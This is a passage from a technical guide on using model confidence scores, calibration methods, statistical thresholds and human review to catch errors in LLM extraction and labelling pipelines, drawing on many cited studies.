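The worst case was the empathy task, where Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items. Only 38.3% of those labels were right, compared with 37.1% of all its labels on the task. Reviewers who checked only the other items would have missed about three-quarters of the errors, about as many as if they had picked the same number of items at random. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were well calibrated on most tasks, but on this one they also had ECEs above 0.5 and were right less than 40% of the time. The problem may therefore lie partly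 in the task or its reference labels, since trained annotators often disagree when they judge empathy.

The next table gives results for Jev and seven of the language models. The cost column shows the average over all 18 tasks, and the other columns show medians over the 15 main tasks.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 items | ECE | Share of items with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
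| Claude Fable 5.1 | $7.90 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $6.08 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1.65 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.02 | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.86 | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.44 | 0.167 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.055 | 0.285 | 82% | 66% |
| Jev | $0.027 | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |

The same threshold creates very different amounts of review work depending on the model. With 10,000 items and these medians, Fable 5.1 would leave about 8,100 items for review and let about 90 errors through unreviewed. GPT-5.6 Sol would leave about 2,400 items for review and let about 2,000 errors through. A team that switches models therefore has to choose its threshold again.

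Some models also fail to return a usable score. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number on 55% of items, apparently to decline to estimate. A pipeline that sends every item without a usable score to a person would have sent reviewers more than half of the items.

Ibrahim and Zaki also tried sending Jev's doubtful items to a language model instead of a person. With a threshold of 80% and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model, the combination cost 56% as much as Gemini alone and had an accuracy of 67.4% on the median task, against Gemini's 67.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cost 27% as much as Haiku alone and had an accuracy of 63.9%, against 62.2%. With Gemma 4 31B and a threshold of 50%, accuracy was 63.8%, against 62.6% for Gemma alone. The combinations could beat the second model because Jev made different mistakes. Jev alone did worse than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, although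 it cost a median of 44 times less.

Confidence was more useful for choosing which items to pass on than for deciding which to accept without review. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of Jev's errors a reviewer would have corrected.

### Product images at Wayfair

In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the furniture retailer Wayfair tested a system for deciding whether a product image could be the main picture in a listing, which required passing all 11 rules. The system could send each of 1,405 images to a cheap model, a more expensive one or a human reviewer. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning turned off in the cheap one and on in the other. The model was right on 68.0% of images without reasoning and 69.3% with it.

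The router is a small network that predicts, from the image and the product description, whether each version will be right. It sends an image to a person if both versions look likely to fail. Otherwise, it uses reasoning only if the expected gain in accuracy justifies the tokens. A simpler router uses the two versions' reported confidence instead, and sends an image to a person if neither score is high enough.

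| | Trained router | Router using reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to people | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on images not sent to people | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning tokens saved, compared with always reasoning | 66.2% | 55.2% |

The third row follows from the first two, because the researchers counted every reviewed image as right. The trained router has no clear advantage in accuracy, because it sent more images to people. If people had checked another 1.7% of images for the simpler router, at least half of the gap would have closed. The trained router's clearer gain is in reasoning tokens. Training it took 6,550 labelled images, which Wayfair already had from its checks before launch. Both routers used another 1,403 to set their thresholds.

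Review guided by either router still raised accuracy much more than random review. Checking 21.7% of the direct model's labels at random would have raised accuracy only to about 75%. The images that the trained router sent to reviewers contained about 41% of the direct model's errors, less than the half assumed in the 10,000-output example. If the reviewers had missed a fifth of those errors, overall accuracy would have been about 80% instead of 82.8%.

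Lyu and colleagues also broke down the errors by rule. For six objective rules, such as whether the image contains text or a person, the two versions never failed on the same image. For four rules that need more judgement, such as whether the product is the main focus, both failed on 14–17% of images. Reviewers may disagree about these rules too, so some of the apparent errors may come from unclear rules. Rewriting such a rule could save reviewers more work than a better confidence score would.

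### Flagging disagreement between models

A pipeline can also choose outputs for review without a confidence score, by running two different models and flagging outputs where they disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method to extract names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories of 1887–1906. The system accepted a field's value if two models from different companies agreed on it, and otherwise showed a reviewer the page and both values. Yi ran two such teams, each with its own pair of models and its own reviewer, and a final reviewer settled the fields where the teams differed.

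Yi measured accuracy on one page with about 380 fields. The four models had word error rates (wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the correct text) of 4.4% to 14.1%. After the first review, the rate was 3.0% for one team and 0.8% for the other, and after the final review it was 0.3%. The first two reviewers corrected 18% and 26% of the fields, and the final reviewer corrected 4%.

The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If their errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong on a field would be the product of their error rates, or about 0.4% for the first pair. But models often make the same mistake, as happened with both errors that survived the final review. In the first, the name "Taibout" was split across two lines, and three of the four models read the hyphen as a letter and returned "Taitbout". Both models in the first pair did this, so no one checked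 the name. In the second pair, one model returned "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout". In the second error, three models missed a faint accent.

Suppose a second model is also wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs. Song, who studied AI reviewers, cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) which found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The table applies that figure to two invented cases.

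| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that both models get wrong | 100 | 400 |
| Outputs with the same wrong answer | 60 | 240 |
| Outputs flagged for review | 1,840 | 1,360 |
| First model's errors among them | 940 | 760 |
| Error rate among the other outputs | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Even with the overlap, reviewing the outputs on which the models disagree finds more errors in fewer reviews than using a score with an AUROC of 0.75. But a second model with the same prices as the first costs about $100, compared with $4.60 for a confidence field. The table also shows that a high rate of agreement can mislead, because when the errors overlap, the models agree more often but a larger share of the outputs they agree on is wrong.

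A team also has less control over the number of reviews, because two answers either match or differ. In Yi's full sample, the two pairs disagreed on 20% and 25% of fields. These rates fell to 12% and 14% only after Yi dropped 150 of the 210 columns of text, mostly ones on which the models did badly. If a team has too many disagreements to review, it could rank them by confidence score.

Yi had a reviewer check 60 of the accepted fields, one from each remaining column, for shared errors. The reviewer found none, which is encouraging, but with a sample this small the true error rate could still be almost 5%. The study also didn't compare the method with a confidence threshold or with ordinary double entry by two people.

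### What a reviewer needs to see

A confidence score can flag an output for review, but the reviewer still has to find any error. If an invoice with 20 extracted values gets a single score of 60%, the reviewer has to check all 20, which takes 100 seconds at five seconds each. Scores for individual values might reduce the check to two values, which would take 10 seconds, but the reviewer would then miss any error in the other 18.

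Yi's review tool works at this finer level, showing the scanned page next to both models' values and highlighting the characters that differ. In Wayfair's system, the router also predicts which of the 11 rules is likely to cause trouble. For long answers, claim-level scores like those of Abbasli and colleagues can help reviewers find the claims to check. None of these studies measured how much time the extra detail saved reviewers.

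Review time also depends on how easily the reviewer can find the source. An extraction pipeline can ask the model to return the line or page region where each value appears. On an invoice, a reviewer who sees 1,500.00 next to the line "Total" can tell at once that it isn't the balance due. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a similar tool for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials. Its users said they spent the time it saved them on finding and judging relevant evidence, which made their work more thorough rather than shorter, though this was not measured.

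Page references can also give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data a person had extracted from ten documents about health and urban planning. They planted 39 errors in the data, and the model detected only 2. It missed entries swapped between columns and between documents, and it cited page numbers when confirming wrong entries as correct.

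The experiment, run in autumn 2024, used a model that is now several generations old and deliberately simple prompts with up to five documents at a time. A current model would probably detect more. With any model, a program can protect against false references by requiring an exact quotation, searching for it on the stated page, and sending the output to a reviewer if it isn't there. Finding the quotation doesn't prove that the value is right, because a wrong value can also appear in the document, as 1,500.00 does on the invoice.

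A reference also doesn't help when the model leaves a value out. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, a 2025 benchmark of data extraction for medical meta-analyses, the models returned mostly correct information but often omitted key items. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that 73% of items were correct on average, 13% wrong, 5% incomplete and 8% missing, so missing items made up about 30% of the problems. Reviewers who see only the values a model returned would never see these omissions, so the pipeline has to list empty fields too.

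In the case study, about 25% of the cost figures were wrong, compared with 9% of the patient characteristics. If such a gap is stable, a team can send every cost figure to a reviewer without scoring the outputs first.

### False alarms in written critiques

A written list of suspected errors gives a reviewer the most detail, but many of the entries may be wrong. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in four set-ups, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them in two.

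Precision (the share of listed findings that matched a planted error) was between 21% and 35%, and recall (the share of planted errors found) was between 20% and 40%. A typical review by one of the three outside models listed 1.5 planted errors and 3.8 other findings. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each finding, confirming each planted error takes about seven minutes, including the time spent checking the other findings.

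The true share of false alarms is probably lower, because a finding also counted as false if it described a real defect that Song hadn't planted. But every piece of work contained five errors. In a pipeline where 90% of outputs are right, most critiques would be of work with no errors, so any findings in them would be false alarms.

A confidence score also flags many correct outputs. In the 10,000-output example, 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged outputs are correct, so precision is 25%. But these false alarms take less work to clear than mistaken written criticisms, because the reviewer only has to confirm one figure on an invoice rather than understand an argument and find the mistake in it.

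The severity labels in the critiques were a weak guide to which findings to check first. The outside models labelled 70% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55% of their false ones. Checking only those findings would have raised precision from about 28% to 33% and missed 30% of the planted errors that the models had found. The labels in Claude's own reviews were more useful, since Claude gave one of those two labels to 55% of its correct findings and 28% of its false ones.

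About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a tool or feature mentioned in the work didn't exist. A reviewing model older than the model it checks may be especially prone to this error.

Two critiques found more errors than one. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 against 82 on the 29 pieces where all the reviews succeeded), so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. Song matched findings to planted errors with a program whose matches no one checked by hand, and it may have undercounted Claude's findings because many were in English. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so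 a human reviewer can't treat an empty list of findings as a sign that the work is correct.

Stewart-Evans and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked for suggestions on the original data, before planting any errors. They judged that only 4 of 15 suggested corrections to citation details and 8 of 38 suggested additions to the key findings might add value. Many of the rest repeated information already in the data.

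### How reviewers respond to model labels

All these calculations assume that a reviewer's judgement doesn't depend on the model's answer. In practice, people often anchor on a suggestion, staying close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 paid annotators, who assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

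The suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of conversations, annotators took 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. These annotators felt more confident in their work, and their labels moved significantly towards the model's. Telling them the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found the suggestions.

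These tasks had several reasonable answers, so moving towards the model's suggestions wasn't always a mistake. Reviewers may be harder to sway when there is one right answer and they have the document at hand, as with the amount due on an invoice. But when Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against labels from people who had seen the suggestions, the models appeared significantly more accurate. A team that uses reviewed outputs as test data could therefore set too lenient a confidence threshold.

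Trials in medical research have found small time savings. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 tasks among five experienced reviewers, who summarised and assessed papers about mpox. Tasks took 27.5 minutes on average with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model and 34.5 minutes without one. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the researchers estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3.

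Accuracy was 100% in both groups, but the trial didn't plant any errors, so this doesn't show that the reviewers would have caught a wrong summary. The trial also studied help with a task that the reviewers did in every case, not how to choose which outputs to check.

*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a test in which two people picked the ten most relevant papers from lists of 100. They found 71% more of the relevant papers and took 44% less time when an AI system called TrialMind had ranked the lists. The ranking worked much like a review queue sorted by score, but two participants are too few to predict the effect on another team.

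Larger trials also face practical problems. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared the usual manual process with extraction by a model and verification by a person. They found it difficult to track working time consistently, and they had to use subjective judgement to decide what counted as an error.

Reviewers in these experiments never saw a confidence score, so the results don't show whether "95%" next to a value makes people check it less carefully, or whether "60%" makes them change values that are right. None of the experiments measured token costs, review time and corrected errors together in a working document pipeline, so the 80% catch rate in the 10,000-output example is an assumption, and a team would need to measure its own rate.

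A pipeline can use a score to choose outputs without showing the reviewer the score. It can also hide the model's answer until the reviewer has made a judgement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, annotators made their own judgements before they saw the model's, and an expert then examined the disagreements. The model still caught some cases that the annotators had overlooked. But the reviewer has to do the whole task, which loses any time saved by starting from the model's answer. Hiding the answer makes most sense for outputs where an error would be serious, or for the labelled answers used to set the threshold.

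## Testing whether the extra step pays in a given pipeline

A team has to test a confidence score on its own documents, because published results rarely show whether it will work there. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results for dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

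### Setting up the trial

The sample should be a random draw from recent inputs, so that it has the same mix of suppliers, layouts and scan quality as the real work. People then record the right answer for each item without seeing the model's answer. Invoices from one supplier tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 invoices from 20 suppliers carry less information than 1,000 from 500.

The pipeline then makes four requests for every item:

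- the plain prompt
- the plain prompt again, unchanged
- the plain prompt with a confidence field
- a follow-up question about the answer from the first plain call

At the lengths in the invoice example, these calls use 9,025 units per invoice, or about $36 for 1,000 invoices on Claude Opus 5.5. Labelling those invoices costs far more, $500 at one minute per invoice and $30 an hour. A team considering a revision pass can run it on the same first answers for another $14.

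For every call, the log should record the input, output and reasoning tokens, the delay, the model version and whether the reply could be parsed. Failed replies have to stay in the results. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, counts ungradable answers as wrong. A missing confidence score is a different failure from a missing answer. In Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters followed the required format only 27.7% of the time, but a more tolerant parser recovered a usable confidence score from 71.6% of the model's replies.

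### Comparisons that isolate the effect

Every arm needs the same first prompt, because otherwise gains from a better prompt can look like a benefit of checking. The follow-up and the revision pass should start from the plain call's answers, and the confidence-field prompt should differ from the plain prompt only by adding that field.

The next step is to compare the results item by item. Suppose the plain prompt gets 950 of 1,000 invoices right and the version with a confidence field gets 955. The field might have fixed five answers and broken none, or fixed 30 and broken 25. McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is 6% for five against none and 59% for 30 against 25. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on medical scanning, uses the exact form of the test when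 fewer than 25 results differ and an approximation otherwise.

Repeating the plain prompt shows how many answers change by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged Qwen3-8B model twice on 200 maths problems, with random token sampling turned off. The second run lost nine right answers and gained six. A team testing a new prompt without this repeat could easily have blamed the prompt for those losses.

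Much of this variation came from the way servers process requests in batches. In a separate test, 16 of the 200 results changed when Xu and colleagues sent 64 requests at a time, but only 4 changed when they sent one at a time. A trial should therefore mix the arms at the same request rate, rather than run one arm at a busy hour and another at night. One repeat gives only a rough estimate of chance variation, as three repeats of the two-run comparison gave rates of 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5%.

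An extra step also has to improve results more than other uses of the same budget would. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with majority votes that used the same number of generated tokens. It tested open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than the vote. In ten of them, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved methods in which the model inspected its own output.

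Mirzaei generated 16 samples per question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure the accuracy of a majority vote at each group size without new calls. A team can do the same, but it should also count input tokens, since a revision pass sends the document again. In the invoice example, a revision pass costs the same as taking two extra samples for a random 72% of invoices and using the majority answer.

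*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) adds another alternative, giving the first call a larger reasoning budget. It also shows why a team needs to run the comparison on its own task. A checking step designed for maths lowered accuracy on commonsense questions, while a vote over five samples raised it but used much more compute.

### How many items the trial needs

The required sample depends on how many answers change as well as on the net gain. If d is the share of items whose result changes and g is the net gain in accuracy, the sample that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level is about:

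n = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

If a revision pass fixes 3% of all answers and breaks 0.5%, it changes the correctness of 3.5% of them (d = 0.035) and raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points (g = 0.025), so the trial needs about 430 items. If the pass fixes 2% and breaks 1%, the trial needs about 2,350.

The formula is a version of one that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses to check model rankings. In the paper's example, separating accuracies of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 shared questions. Three of the five calculators and formulas tested give about half that number if the user starts with their result for separate samples and then applies the usual correction for shared questions. The formula assumes that items are independent. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs among the top ten models were too close to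 separate at this standard. Allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject raised the number to 6.

Averaging over repeated runs can reduce the noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between runs on the same question from the variation between questions. On the 164 HumanEval programming problems, the scores of two models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable from noise if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to 2–4. Averaging can't make up for a sample with too few invoices or the wrong ones.

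The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of errors in the sample. With 400 invoices and 95% accuracy, there are only 20 errors. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.75 is about ±0.11, which covers most of the range found for stated confidence. Four times as many invoices would halve that margin.

### How the measurement changes the result

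The trial should measure each confidence signal exactly as the pipeline will use it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show how much can go wrong otherwise. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

Each model gave an answer and a stated probability in the same reply. Kim and Kang then measured the answer's token probability, changing only the text that came before the answer and keeping the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed. They used three versions of the preceding text: the bare question, the question with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, and the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

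| Signal and context | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of token probability hardly changed because large increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. With the bare question, the ECEs of stated confidence and token probability differed by 0.304 on average, whichever was better. Switching to the original prompt changed this gap by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap's original size. The signal with the lower ECE switched in 8 of the 20 settings, and the confidence intervals supported all eight reversals.

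AUROC also reversed in eight settings with the same level of support. The AUROC gap was 0.145 with the bare question and changed by 0.189. Token probability ranked the answers better under the original prompt in all 20 settings. Rescaling the scores can't produce that change, so the text before the answer affected both which answers looked doubtful and how high the scores were.

The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the position of the answer. Moving "Answer:" into the model's reply changed the ECE gap by 0.031 on average, while adding an instruction to give only a short answer changed it by 0.175. Grading answers by exact match changed the gap by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. Using different formulas for ECE changed it by at most 0.027.

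Stated confidence also changed with wording when Kim and Kang supplied the answer themselves. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 0.114. Across all the datasets, a correct answer scored only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one. A follow-up call that reformats an amount before asking about it could get a different score for the same claim.

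The main effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it was small for four of the five original models on multiple-choice questions. The study covered short English answers without reasoning and no closed models, so the size of the effect may be different in a current commercial pipeline. Its reporting checklist is still a good template for a trial record:

- the full prompt and settings that produced the answer
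- confirmation that the score and the label refer to that same answer
- the full text before the answer when reading token probability, including the chat template, and the point where the answer starts
- the method of combining token probabilities
- the answer format and the rule for marking an answer right
- AUROC or another ranking measure next to ECE, and the method of grouping answers for ECE
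- confidence intervals for the difference between signals on the same answers
- the source and exact wording of any answer that the pipeline supplies for rating

### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration is the rescaling described earlier, fitted on one set of labelled answers and tested on another. Suppose 200 answers have only three stated scores:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated score |
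|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The stated scores have an ECE of 0.155. If new answers follow the same pattern, the recalibrated scores have an ECE of zero. AUROC stays at 0.67 because the three groups stay in the same order. The pipeline can still accept 100 answers with 15% wrong, 160 with 19% wrong, or all 200 with 25% wrong. But a rule that accepts answers with at least 90% confidence, which used to let through 160 answers, now accepts none, because even the most accurate group is only 85% correct.

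Isotonic regression produces the last column of this table. It fits the best set of steps that never go down as the stated score rises. If the answers at 90% had been right more often than those at 95%, it would have merged the two groups. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) − b))

Here c is the stated confidence. A stated 100% has to be lowered slightly first, for example to 99.5%, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. If a is positive, Platt scaling keeps distinct scores distinct and in the same order.

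Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually give similar calibration. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found differences in expected calibration error of only 0.01–0.03 among Platt scaling, isotonic regression and simple grouping. But in Shen's tests of 11 open models on two sets of questions, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3, which leaves fewer possible thresholds. Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice when the pipeline will apply a threshold, especially with few labels.

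Shen also tested temperature scaling, a simpler method that leaves out b. It can't move a score from above 50% to below it, so it fails on a model that is usually confident and usually wrong. For a Gemma model with 25.5% accuracy on school science questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. AUROC was 0.516, so even the well-calibrated scores were almost useless for finding errors.

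About 100 labels can be enough to improve calibration substantially. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a trained scorer had an expected calibration error of 0.271 on subjects missing from its training data. Platt scaling on about 100 labelled answers from each new group of subjects reduced the error to 0.050, but it couldn't restore the ranking ability the scorer had lost on those subjects.

Recalibration also has to use scores from the final prompt. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in another, the Brier score was worse in all 20 settings, by 0.049 to 0.149 on average depending on the method and the direction of transfer.

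### Choosing a threshold

A team can choose the lowest confidence threshold at which accepted answers meet its accuracy target, then test it on other answers. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, did this with 10,705 answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 81% of which were right. They split the answers into ten parts and tested each part with a threshold chosen on the other nine.

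The model's stated confidence had a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, but no threshold on it gave accepted answers that were 90% accurate. A trained probe on the model's internal states had an ECE of 0.22 before rescaling, yet it could accept 85.5% of answers at 90% accuracy. The separate test also showed that, for a scorer that read only the text, the threshold chosen for 97% accuracy gave 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what was intended.

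A threshold can also fail on new kinds of input. Alves and Vermeersch chose a new threshold for six other question sets, but the probe could still accept only 20.7% of answers at a 95% target, compared with 62.1% on the original questions.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

A threshold that met its target on a sample may have done so by luck. The Clopper-Pearson bound allows for this by giving the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the sample. If 4 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% upper bound is 8.9%. If the team picked the threshold from ten candidates, any of the ten could have met the target by luck, and correcting for this raises the bound to about 12%. Even with no errors, the team needs 59 accepted answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

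Shen applied this method with 200 labels for each combination of model and task. With a 20% limit on errors among accepted answers, a threshold passed for 3 of 22 combinations. With a 10% limit, none passed, although the best model was 91.8% accurate on one task. When no threshold passes, the cause may therefore be a small sample rather than a weak model.

Conformal risk control methods also choose a threshold from labelled data. The standard form limits an average loss that can only rise as the threshold falls. The share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted outputs may fall as the threshold falls. The two rates differ most when few outputs are accepted, so a team should check which one a guarantee limits.

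All these guarantees hold only if future items resemble the labelled ones, and none of them covers an individual invoice. When Shen moved thresholds from science questions to questions about common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Changing the prompt can also push the risk over the limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold with a 10% risk limit had an actual risk of 20.3% after the prompt was changed to request step-by-step reasoning. Refitting the threshold to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the model answered fewer questions.

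### After a model update

A threshold that works for one model version can fail for the next, even if the prompt stays the same. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive models rate research papers. With one version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the prompt or the software around the model moved either model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two models stayed between 43 and 79 points.

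*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) sorts such changes by what a team can do about them. It proposes testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it to score anything important.

| Change in the scores | How to recognise it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores rise or fall together | The order of the items stays much the same | Recalibrate |
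| Items change places | The order differs more than between two runs of the same version | Score everything again or keep the old model |
| Scores bunch together | More than half of the items get the same score | Don't use the new scores |

The most serious problem was with Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of research proposals the same score while still writing a specific assessment of each. The average score alone would have suggested only that the new version was more lenient. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was easier to handle. The two versions put 33% of proposals on different sides of a fixed cut-off, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. These models were judging other people's work, so the figures may not apply to confidence in their own answers, but a threshold on either kind of score can fail in the same ways.

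*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible and keeping a set of labelled items to rerun after any change of provider, version or settings. If reliability clearly falls, the team pauses or returns to the old version. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple warning measure, the share of requests whose outcome changes, for example from "accept" to "send for review". It misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one and the pipeline accepts both, so the team still has to check accuracy.

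### Auditing accepted outputs

Reviewers who see only low-scoring outputs can't tell whether the accepted ones are getting worse. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review some high-confidence answers, both to detect changes and to provide new labels. The sample has to be a random draw from everything the pipeline accepted. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the team needs about:

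n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 checks. At one minute each, they take 7.6 hours and cost about $228. A margin of 1 point needs about 1,825 checks. The number is almost the same whether the pipeline accepts 50,000 invoices a month or five million, so auditing is relatively cheap for a large pipeline.

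If reviewers find 23 errors in 456 outputs, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 3.4% to 7.5%. This method is more accurate for small percentages. The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss errors. For example, if they catch only 80% of errors, a true rate of 5% will look like 4%. Having a second person independently check part of the sample can show how many errors the reviewers miss.

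### When to remove the step

A pipeline should drop its confidence score if nothing uses it, if accepted and flagged outputs have about the same error rate, or if no threshold on new labelled data meets the accuracy target while accepting a useful share of outputs. Recalibrating again won't help in any of these cases.

A checking step can also stop working without any visible failure. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried. A team should therefore log how often each step changes an answer or sends an item elsewhere, and question any step whose rate is close to zero.

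An extra step can raise a pipeline's cost without improving its results. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested controllers that sent an AI agent advice during 21 tasks, including requests to verify its work. The decision model Jev raised the cost by 19%, a set of fixed rules by 24% and a small language model by 47%, but none of them improved the success rate. A placebo controller left the cost almost unchanged.

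Before testing a revision pass, the team can work out how many errors it must fix to cover its cost. If the pass costs about $14 per 1,000 invoices and correcting a wrong amount later costs $5, it has to fix at least three more invoices per thousand than it breaks. The plain prompt is the better choice if the pass falls short of that, and extra samples are better if they fix more invoices at the same price.
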